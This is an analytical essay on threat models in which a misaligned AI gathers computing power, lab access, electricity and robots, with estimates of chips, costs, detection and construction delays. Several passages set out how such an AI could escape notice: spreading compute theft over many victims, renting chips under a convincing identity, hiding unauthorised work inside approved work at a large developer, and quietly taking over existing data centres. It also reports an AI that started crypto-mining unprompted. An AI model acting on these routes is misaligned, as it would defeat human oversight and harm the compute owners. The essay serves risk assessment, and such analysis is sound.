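| Copies | Chips | Rent per day | Share of world stock, end of 2025 | Share of world stock, end of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $600 | 0.00005% | 0.00002% |
| 1,000 | 240 | $36,000 | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 240,000 | $36 million | 3% | 1% |

A copy in this example writes about 3 million tokens a day. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees used AI to write about a million tokens each per day, and that some Apple engineers have an allowance worth about 5 million. A copy therefore writes roughly as much as AI writes for one heavy user.

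The result depends strongly on the third assumption. If each copy read 25,000 tokens instead of 128,000 for every 1,000 it wrote, a million copies would need only about 20,000 chips and cost $3 million a day. Agents would also need fewer chips if they kept earlier text in memory instead of processing it again. A larger model would need more chips.

Under the table's assumptions, the 300 million copies in Holden Karnofsky's scenario would need 72 million chips, more than three times the stock projected for the end of 2026. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 72 million early in 2028, but the AI would then need every chip in the world.

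### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power tracked since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines company disclosures with outside analysts' estimates, and its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. It converts chips to H100 equivalents by peak speed, which is not quite the same as how much useful work they do. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, although OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

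Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers use. The last column below applies the calculation for a million copies to each developer, assuming that all its chips run only these copies and are as efficient as the GB200 and GB300.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Copies they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
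| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 3.0 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.1 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.1 million |

Together these five used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than half of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running at the time. Manufacturers had sold another 4 million, but these were probably still awaiting installation, so no software could use them.

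The stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI puts the rate in 2023 at about sixfold. The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, because agents also depend on memory and connections between chips. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

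Fast growth in computing power makes misuse harder to find, since a theft of fixed size becomes a smaller share of the total every year. Operators that are always installing new machines also have a poor idea of what normal use looks like. However, Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold. When customers are waiting for chips, owners have a strong reason to check what each chip is doing.

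### Few owners and large sites

Concentrated ownership should make it easier to find an AI that is collecting computing power. Any AI that needs hundreds of thousands of good chips will probably have to use some that belong to the five largest owners. These companies have professional security staff and are few enough to warn each other about a suspicious customer.

However, a company that owns chips may not know what they are being used for. A cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses, but it generally doesn't examine the customer's calculations, which may be secret or belong to a competitor. Anthropic rents the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, which also develops AI. SpaceX can presumably see that the chips are busy, but only Anthropic would know whether they are running the right jobs. In the ROME case, the cloud company's firewall detected the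 traffic, but the team needed its own training records to explain it.

Owners outside the five largest held the other 29% of the stock at the end of 2025. That was almost 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 10 million copies on the same assumptions. None of these owners can see more than a small part of it.

Because computing power is concentrated, an AI could also gain a great deal of it from a single company. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI was aiming to expand its Colossus 2 site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, enough to run 2.4 million copies. An agent with wide permissions at such a site would not need to collect chips elsewhere, although copies in one place are easier to shut down than scattered ones.

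Concentrated ownership probably helps against an AI that has escaped and has to gather computing power from outside. It helps much less against an AI that already works for one of the big owners or their largest customers, and may make that case worse.

### Criminals who steal computing power

People also steal computing power, and some now use AI to do it. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), published in October, describes one attempt. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, criminals sent it the full instructions for an agent, expecting a real model to carry them out. The model was supposed to look for more targets, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

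Unlike ROME, which started mining without instructions, this agent pursued goals that criminals had chosen. Since the decoy didn't run the criminals' tools, the discovery shows what they were trying to do but not how often they succeeded. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Markovic (2026) explained in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that most came from people or programs searching for AI services, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed settings files.

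The victims lose processing time if they run a model on their own machines, or money if they pay a supplier for each token. The thieves get free computing power and anonymity, and they avoid having a supplier ban their accounts.

A decoy can't show how long these thefts last, because nobody depends on it for work or pays for what the thieves use. On a paid account, the next bill should reveal a large theft if somebody checks it. A company that runs its own machines may notice only that they have become slow or use more electricity. According to Markovic, the targets include test systems that companies set up in a hurry, and the mining software seems intended for camera servers. A slow camera server could easily go unnoticed for months.

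Such machines would be less useful to a misaligned AI than to a criminal. Mining is easy to divide among many weak computers, whereas the model in the cost example needs at least three of the best chips with fast connections between them. A thousand camera servers might earn a criminal some money, but they couldn't usefully run one copy of that model. Hijacking an AI service lets the thief use the victim's model, but not run their own. A misaligned AI might give the victim's model work to do, but it couldn't count on that model sharing its goals. Smaller models run on cheaper machines, so these limits would matter less to an AI that could achieve its goals with weaker copies.

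### How large a theft could stay hidden

A theft of computing power is harder to notice when the victim normally spends more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. Enough chips for a thousand copies of the AI would cost 0.03% of that, so Anthropic would be unlikely to notice the theft from its bills. The same theft would add more than $1 million to a small company's monthly bill of $10,000, and someone would presumably call the supplier. Chips for a million copies would cost a third of Anthropic's spending, and people there would almost certainly ask why their work had stopped.

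An AI could try to divide a large theft among many victims, for example by taking 240 chips from each of 1,000 companies. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of discovering its theft on any given day. About ten companies would discover their thefts on the first day, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 23,000. To keep a million copies running, the AI would have to find roughly ten new victims every day, each with 240 good chips it could take.

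But ten companies could each discover the program without anyone understanding the whole operation. Each company might assume that it had caught an ordinary criminal, remove the program and never tell the others. The ROME team first suspected a faulty setting or a break-in, and in 2026 OpenAI's engineers took from May to July to understand the unauthorised traffic they had seen. As this kind of crime becomes more common, blaming an ordinary criminal will seem more reasonable.

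A misaligned AI might find it easier to rent computing power than to steal it. If a thousand or more copies share chips, each copy costs about $36 a day to run, or $1.50 an hour. An AI that could do paid work over the internet might earn that easily, and it would then need only a convincing identity and a supplier with spare chips. That seems achievable for a thousand copies. A million copies would cost about $13 billion a year, close to the most that Anthropic agreed to pay in the Colossus deal, and a supplier would want to know a lot about a new customer of that size.

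A misaligned AI would have the best chance of using a lot of computing power unnoticed if it were already doing approved work at a large developer. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, ordinary growth adds 3% in little more than a day, so a 3% increase from unauthorised work would not stand out in the totals. To find it, somebody would have to check what the agents were doing.

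## Automated laboratories

An AI with plenty of chips would still have to test its designs on real materials, but it could also rent laboratory equipment from a cloud laboratory. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a forum post from March 2026, counts only a handful that a scientist or start-up could hire. Contracts with one of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, reportedly started above $250,000 a year. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, opened a much cheaper service in March 2026.

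### One order from start to finish

Suppose a customer has designed ten versions of a protein and wants to know which ones a laboratory can make. Ginkgo Cloud Lab lists a test for this at $39 a sample, with results in 5–10 days, so testing all ten would cost $390.

*Cloud labs and other new actors in the biotechnology ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) reports that cloud laboratories generally ask customers to set up a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment. The customer then specifies the experiment in the laboratory's software. Ginkgo's customers can describe it in ordinary language to an AI agent called EstiMate, which, according to Ginkgo Bioworks, immediately works out whether the laboratory's instruments can do the job and what it will cost. This estimate does not cover the experiment's purpose.

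In March 2026, according to a forum post, running an experiment at a cloud laboratory was an involved process in which the provider's staff discussed the method and its purpose with the customer. This may be changing for standard tests. By July, Ginkgo Cloud Lab had published ordering instructions for AI agents. An agent looks up the available tests, submits an email address and the details of the experiment, and receives a link to a payment page. Ginkgo's staff may still review the order before running it, but the customer can place it without talking to anyone.

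The laboratory, or the company that supplies its DNA, may also check the customer's identity and screen the order for dangerous biological material. Scheduling software then assigns the order time on the machines, which are shared among many jobs.

People prepare the reagents (the chemicals and biological ingredients of an experiment) and load them into the machines, along with plastic plates that have hundreds of tiny wells. Some cloud laboratories let customers post their own samples. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* reports that Ginkgo's cloud laboratory accepted no customer samples at its launch and returned only data. That laboratory would therefore not have worked for Yudkowsky's mail-order plan, which requires a physical delivery.

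From here, machines do most of the work. Each of Ginkgo's carts holds one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser or an incubator, and robotic arms and a track move the plates from cart to cart. The machines mix the ingredients, keep the plates warm while the protein forms, and measure how much protein each well contains. Many cloud laboratories show customers the data almost as it comes in and let them adjust the experiment. At the end, the customer downloads a report. Ginkgo takes payment with the order, so whoever checks the customer's card or account is the person most likely to question the cost.

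Several people may handle an order like this without learning its purpose. The technician sees labelled bottles and plates, and the finance department sees a $390 charge.

### Steps that still need human hands

Automated laboratories still need people in 2026, most obviously for loading and unloading, but also for repairs. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, bake and X-ray powders in search of better materials. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem, but would have no particular reason to look into an experiment that ran smoothly.

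People also supply experience. Brockmann and colleagues found that customers still needed some knowledge of laboratory work to set sensible goals and foresee likely failures, and that someone standing next to an experiment can catch mistakes earlier. Robots could not yet perform some techniques. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that mistakes are more serious in a laboratory than in text, because a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

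A misaligned AI could pay for technicians' help at an automated laboratory, since they load reagents for any customer. But it could not run the laboratory if the staff walked out.

### GPT-5 and the cheaper protein

The best-documented case of an AI directing laboratory work is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo, which published the results in February 2026. They asked GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, to make a glowing protein more cheaply. The method was cell-free protein synthesis, which takes the protein-making machinery out of bacteria and runs it in a mixture of DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. The number of possible mixtures is enormous, and small changes can matter a lot.

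GPT-5 designed plates of different mixtures. Software rejected designs the machines could not carry out, Ginkgo's robots ran the rest, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds in six months, with 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. Including other tests, the project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures.

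| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 began with no examples or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, analysis software, a rival laboratory's paper, fuller data, better DNA and better cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Much the same set-up, with more results |
| 6 | 128 | Grading of GPT-5's reasoning against a checklist written by experts |

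The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The recipe also produced 27% more protein per litre.

People did more than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. They chose the problem, the measure of success and the limits on what GPT-5 could try. They prepared and loaded the reagents, bought the new ingredients, improved the DNA and the cell extract, and wrote all the instructions that ran the machines. The $422 result came from small tubes that people tested by hand. In the robots' plates, the same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein per litre. Another of GPT-5's recipes, at $430 per gram, did much better in the plates and made nearly three times as much protein as the earlier record-holder did there.

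It's hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5, because the big jump came in round 4, when the team changed several things at once. Buntz (2026) reported in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to the Stanford one. But GPT-5 had suggested one of the rival paper's most important savings, a cheaper substitute for an expensive ingredient, before it had access to the paper. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had fundamental design flaws.

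OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that the results cover one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected six and a second test detected nine. The project shows that a 2025 model could manage a long series of experiments and learn from them. But inventing an unfamiliar technology would be much harder than this search through mixtures of mostly known ingredients, which had a quick and clear measure of success.

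### Two systems from autumn 2026

Chalmers University of Technology's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (September 2026) describes an upgrade to Eve, a robot scientist built for drug research. Researchers at the Swedish university added large language models and gave the system a great deal of information about baker's yeast. Eve could then identify open questions itself, whereas with GPT-5 people had picked the question. It could also propose experiments, evaluate the results and refine its own knowledge.

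Google described a system called VERID in October. It keeps a constantly updated digital copy of the laboratory bench, including how much liquid is in each well, and checks every plan for problems such as collisions before a robot carries it out. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) recounts a search for molecules that recognise myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. VERID found a molecule that appeared to be better, but control experiments showed that it did not recognise the target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google still has scientists review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot, and calls VERID a research prototype. The article doesn't give the number of experiments or rounds, so VERID is difficult to compare with the GPT-5 project.

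### Can better reasoning replace experiments?

An AI can already analyse results and design experiments much faster than a laboratory can run them. In the GPT-5 project, analysing one round's data and designing the next took about an hour, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so instant analysis and design would have saved only about three hours. Analysis, design and one standard 20-hour incubation together account for less than a day of each round. The rest presumably went on preparing solutions, running plates in batches, waiting for machines and making decisions.

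People disagree about how many experiments an AI much smarter than humans would need. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that such an AI could learn from less evidence than people require, because it would see more in each result and rule out more ideas before testing them. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for science, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" and do not depend on the number of experiments. Lila still runs laboratories, so his claim is the more modest one that better reasoning would pick better experiments.

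James Fodor, a critic of takeover scenarios, argued in 2022 that research depends on materials, precise equipment, good data and hands-on know-how as well as intelligence, and that most new designs go through many cycles of testing. He noted that the number of academic articles published each year had grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious increase in the rate of progress. He thought that even an AI far more capable than people would need years to design and build something like a working nanofactory, though it might speed up science somewhat.

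The count of articles is weak evidence, because later discoveries may be harder and a hundred times as many papers is not the same as one much better scientist. Fodor's point about data is stronger. One reader replied by citing AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories used to have to measure one by one. AlphaFold shows that prediction can replace many experiments, but Brad Ringeisen, who directs a genome-editing institute in California, attributes its success to a large, carefully curated dataset. Those data came from earlier laboratory work, and nobody has such a collection for most of what an AI might try to invent.

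The GPT-5 project offers some evidence for both sides. GPT-5 identified the cheaper ingredient by reasoning, which saved some searching. But for the first three rounds, the team also had another language model criticise and score the designs in advance, and the best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores. The team did not consider this conclusive, but it suggests that the scoring model could not predict which mixtures would work. OpenAI and its competitors have since released much better models, and repeating the project with one of them would show whether it needs fewer rounds.

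Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty doubts that laboratory experiments will ever become unnecessary. Neither she nor Beam is neutral, because her company sells experiments and Beam's sells reasoning.

### A project of twenty rounds

Suppose an AI wants to develop something new, and the project takes 20 rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before. A round takes three days in the laboratory. Human scientists would also need, say, four days per round to study the results and plan the next step, so they would finish in

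20 × (3 + 4) = 140 days.

An AI that thinks instantly saves the 80 days of planning, but the laboratory work still takes 60 days. To go faster, the AI has to run several rounds at once or skip some.

Running successive rounds at once means preparing for results that nobody has yet. If each experiment has ten possible results, the laboratory can run the first one together with ten versions of the second. Four rounds at once would take

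1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 experiments.

The project would then take five such batches and finish in 15 days, but it would require 5,555 experiments instead of 20. At $39 each, the cost would rise from $780 to about $217,000. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 5,555 mixtures for GPT-5, so the number is feasible, but an order that large is harder to overlook. Preparing for every result of all 20 rounds at once would take about 10¹⁹ experiments, which no laboratory could run. The method also fails whenever a round needs something the previous round produced, such as a colony of modified cells.

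| Assumption | Steps that must follow one another | Laboratory time plus planning |
|---|---|---|
| People plan each round | 20 | 140 days |
| Thinking takes no time | 20 | 60 days |
| The AI also skips half the rounds | 10 | 30 days |
| The AI skips none but runs four rounds at once | 5 | 15 days |
| The AI skips half and runs four at once | 3 | 9 days |
| Thinking takes no time, but one round in five fails and needs repeating | 25 on average | 75 days |

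Fodor's side is right that fast thinking alone would not produce a new technology in days. But the other side's argument requires only a moderate reduction in experiments, which would still make a large difference. The mail-order story depends on an extreme reduction, because an AI working one round at a time could fit only two of this project's 20 rounds into a week and would have to get the other 18 right without testing them.

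Three days per round is also optimistic for a customer who has to order each one separately. Ginkgo Cloud Lab gives turnaround times of five days to three weeks, so 20 successive orders would take 100 to 420 days. At the pace of the last three GPT-5 rounds, they would take about 400 days. An AI that ran a laboratory for its owner could avoid much of the queueing and finish in closer to 60 days.

Automated laboratories can also produce wrong results. The A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but one of its best-known papers, a 2023 report of dozens of new materials made within days, later needed a correction. Outside researchers had questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. An AI working in secret could not count on outsiders to find such errors, so it would have to run more rounds of checks itself or risk building on a mistake.

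### Checks on customers and orders

Most existing checks come from the trade in synthetic DNA. Suppliers can check who is ordering and screen orders for genetic material from dangerous organisms or toxins. Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?* summarises US guidance that suppliers should follow up if a customer's identity, payment or delivery arrangements seem unusual.

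In the United States these checks were voluntary until recently. *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, an opinion article in The Scientist, warns that a supplier that skips them may win the order. On 5 November 2026 the US government published a policy that makes them compulsory for part of the market. 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and screen orders. The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it will not be fully in force until October 2027. The bioengineer Drew Endy called it real progress but was unsure whether the agency responsible would get enough money to carry it out.

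The policy does not cover researchers without federal funding. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could close this gap with legislation that has already been drafted. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

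There is less information on how well the checks work. Two of the four goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. Presumably the industry has not met these goals yet. In a 2026 experiment, Acelas and colleagues gave human screeners and AI models 41 customer profiles with simulated orders. The people passed about 80% of the checks, and the best model passed 90% at less than a tenth of the cost. AI may therefore make customer checks better and cheap enough for small suppliers.

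Brockmann and colleagues judged in 2025 that screening at cloud laboratories was limited and that many new companies knew little about their legal duties. Export controls can apply when a customer abroad sends materials or receives technical data, but whether they do depends heavily on the case. The researchers still thought it highly unlikely that anyone could use a cloud laboratory to produce chemical or biological weapons on a military scale without detection.

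All these checks are meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological or chemical material, but a misaligned AI might want other things from a laboratory. An AI that wanted a better battery or a new material for chips would order nothing dangerous, and if it worked for a real company, the customer's identity would be genuine too. The staff of a cloud laboratory might still ask what the experiments were for, but only if they continue to handle the orders themselves.

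## Electricity, factories and robots

Chips and laboratory machines stop when the power fails, and people keep the power on. To operate without people, an AI would have to generate electricity, cool its chips, make spare parts and new chips, transport them, and repair whatever broke. Software already plans much of this work and robots do some of it, but in 2026 a great deal still requires manual labor.

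### A year in one data centre

A data centre with 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would be about as large as any running in 2026. Technicians would work there every day, replacing failed chips, power supplies and cables. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that such chips last about five to seven years. At that rate, technicians would replace 200 to 270 chips a day on average, though presumably fewer in the first year, when the chips are new.

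Mechanics maintain the cooling system by changing filters, mending leaks, replacing worn pumps and treating the water to keep it from corroding the pipes. Electricians inspect the switches and transformers, replace old batteries and regularly test the backup generators. Lorry drivers bring fuel and parts. Sooner or later a digger cuts a fibre-optic cable, and a crew has to find the break and join the ends. The site also needs guards, cleaners, fire inspectors and roofers.

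A few hundred people can probably do all this, and an AI could direct them. The AI could read the sensors, decide which pump to replace, order a new one and book a mechanic, but the mechanic would still have to install it.

Far more people work outside the fence, running power stations, repairing lines after storms and making the pumps, and their employers have suppliers of their own. Chips are probably the hardest thing to replace. AI Impacts points out that only a few companies can do each step of making them, and that much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that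 companies will already have trained AIs on this work, because automating it is profitable, or that AIs will learn well enough to work it out by trial and error. But she guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people.

### From one server to a gigawatt

A company filing that Epoch AI cites gives the power needs of one large expansion. At Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Memphis, Tennessee, 220,000 GB300 chips came with just over 400 megawatts (MW) of computing power. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts (kW), so each chip, with its share of the equipment around it, needs about

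400,000 kW ÷ 220,000 = 1.8 kW,

roughly as much as a portable electric heater. Cooling and other overheads typically raise a site's total by a factor of about 1.3, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which also equates one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, with the use of around a million American homes.

The table applies these figures to the model from the earlier cost example. The last row is the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI assumes a lower overhead of 1.2 for companies like Amazon.

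| What is running | Chips | Computing equipment | Whole site | Equivalent in American homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server (one copy) | 4 | 7 kW | 9 kW | 9 |
| 1,000 copies | 240 | 440 kW | 570 kW | 570 |
| 10,000 chips | 10,000 | 18 MW | 24 MW | 24,000 |
| 1 million copies | 240,000 | 440 MW | 570 MW | 570,000 |
| New Carlisle, November 2026 | – | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | 1.2 million |

The 10,000 chips use about as much electricity as a small town. New Carlisle's computing equipment alone can draw more than the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 MW on average. The figures for the chips and New Carlisle are maximums, and a site doesn't always run at full power.

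### What can hide and what shows

If unauthorised work replaces approved work on a busy chip, the site's electricity meter reading hardly changes. On idle chips, a thousand copies would add at most 440 kW, or 0.04% of what New Carlisle's equipment can draw. Pausing a large training run can change a site's load by much more than that. Even 10,000 chips would use less than 2% of what the equipment can draw, though by then someone would probably have noticed that the chips were missing.

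A new site is much harder to overlook, because nearly all the electricity that goes into chips comes out as heat, and the large chillers that remove it are visible from above. Epoch AI estimates a site's power by measuring the chillers in satellite pictures, and also uses permits, company statements and sometimes thermal images. Three estimates for Colossus 2 in June 2026 agreed quite well: the company's figures implied at least 830 MW of computing equipment, the cooling suggested about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) also covers sites outside the United States, and estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

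Outside observers can still miss a lot. Epoch AI reckons that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 1,300 MW for a 1,000 MW site would be within that range, and the margin is wide enough to hide an extra 10,000 chips. Epoch AI also finds sites below 100 MW harder to spot, and on the assumptions above, 100 MW of chips could run about 230,000 copies of the model. The electricity supplier, and presumably the local planning office, would know about a site of that size.

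Very large projects attract public attention long before they open. On 29 November 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was getting a connection for almost 1 GW more from the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted that the authority had given no size or date for the connection, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. In Arizona, SpaceX has asked for up to 6 GW for another site, about five times the total for New Carlisle. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, amid a dispute there, had asked the county to delay a vote planned for 9 December.

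Neighbours also have their own reasons to scrutinise data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Local objections can force a company to disclose how much power it wants, but they're unlikely to reveal who or what will use the chips.

### Queues for power

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. But the IEA's main forecast for 2030 in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) stayed close to the previous year's, because shortages of equipment and power limit how quickly companies can build.

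The table combines the IEA's waiting times, as *The IEA Weighs in* reports them, with a mid-2025 survey in Power Magazine and Epoch AI's construction records. Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and power stations use step-up transformers to feed the grid.

| What a builder needs | Time |
|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 5 years |
| Large transformer | 2–3 years |
| Step-up transformer | 144 weeks on average, almost 3 years |
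| High-end memory chips | 1–2 years |
| Construction, from the first work to 1 GW | 1–3.6 years |

The worst cases take longer, with some high-capacity transformers taking up to four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) in May. Waits for grid connections and planning consent vary so much by place that a single figure would mislead. An IEA chart of bottlenecks, which runs to six years, includes grid connections and new power lines. Enlit, an energy-industry publication, reports that the IEA counted more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in connection queues, including wind and solar farms as well as data centres.

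A builder can wait for several of these things at once, so the longest wait matters more than the total. A builder can also pay to move up the queue. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, describes how Anthropic took over another firm's orders for more than 1.7 GW of generators. A rich AI acting through a company might do the same, but it would have to expect press coverage, as Anthropic's purchase received. Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but not the wait for turbines. Companies have proposed 70 GW of generation at data centres, but only 5.6 GW is under construction.

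An AI that needed a new gigawatt of power for itself would therefore probably have to stay undetected for at least a year, and more likely several.

### Taking over what already runs

These delays don't apply to a data centre that is already running. It can change users without a new building or grid connection, as it did when Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Satellite pictures from before and after would look much the same. A power station or factory can also come under new control without construction, as soon as its staff or control system accepts somebody else's instructions.

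Construction delays are a strong objection only if the AI has to build something big before it can take control. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that an AI could use the machines people have already built. However, the staff who run those machines know what the plant normally makes, so they might notice a change, and some of them can cut the power by hand.

Delays would also limit how fast the AI could grow after gaining control, but perhaps not by much at first, because people have already ordered a lot of what it would use. Epoch AI expects the New Carlisle site to grow from 1,037 MW to 1,925 MW by 2028. An AI that secretly controlled the company using the site could nearly double its electricity supply there by letting the planned construction continue.

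### The industrial explosion

Over a longer period, AIs might speed up construction itself. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought tries to work out how fast physical industry could grow if robots could build more robots and the factories that make them. It expects this growth to start later and be slower than the rapid improvement of AI software, because making millions of robots would take years.

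In Forethought's first stage, people still do the physical work and AIs direct them. Workers might carry cameras and microphones so an AI could watch and advise them. Forethought guesses that individual workers would become twice as productive, that better management would triple output, and that people who had lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. This stage could begin while robots are still clumsy.

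Robots then take over the physical jobs, until a network of factories can reproduce itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long such a network would take to double.

By one estimate, American manufacturing produced about half the value of its physical capital in 2022, so at that rate it would need roughly two years to replace itself. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

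The other asks how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 = 0.42 years,

or five months. But the robots would soon fill the existing factories, and building new ones in a hurry is expensive, which stretches the estimate to one or two years. Cheap planning by AI brings it back to about one.

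Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on the record of other industries, Forethought thinks the number of robots would probably have to double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. In the last stage, very small machines would build things much as living cells do, and doubling could take days or weeks. The evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

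Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and is less confident in it than in its other work. The paper gives the first doubling time as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another, while the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Measuring industry in dollars is also a problem, because a billion dollars' worth of cars can't be turned into a billion dollars' worth of robot factories, and a shortage of one part can delay everything else. Forethought accepts that a single slow-growing type of equipment could be a bottleneck. Electrical transformers look like a good candidate in 2026.

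Whatever its speed, nobody could miss an industrial explosion, so it fits the open handover in *AI 2027* better than any story of theft.

### Robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number would double in eight years. Many of these robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat the same few movements. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

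Humanoid robots matter more for self-sufficiency, because most buildings, tools and machines suit human bodies. Estimates of how many were shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 worldwide, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) put the figure at 19,100. However, 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quoted the head of an industry body as saying that China alone had shipped more than 40,000. The three counts may cover different kinds of machine.

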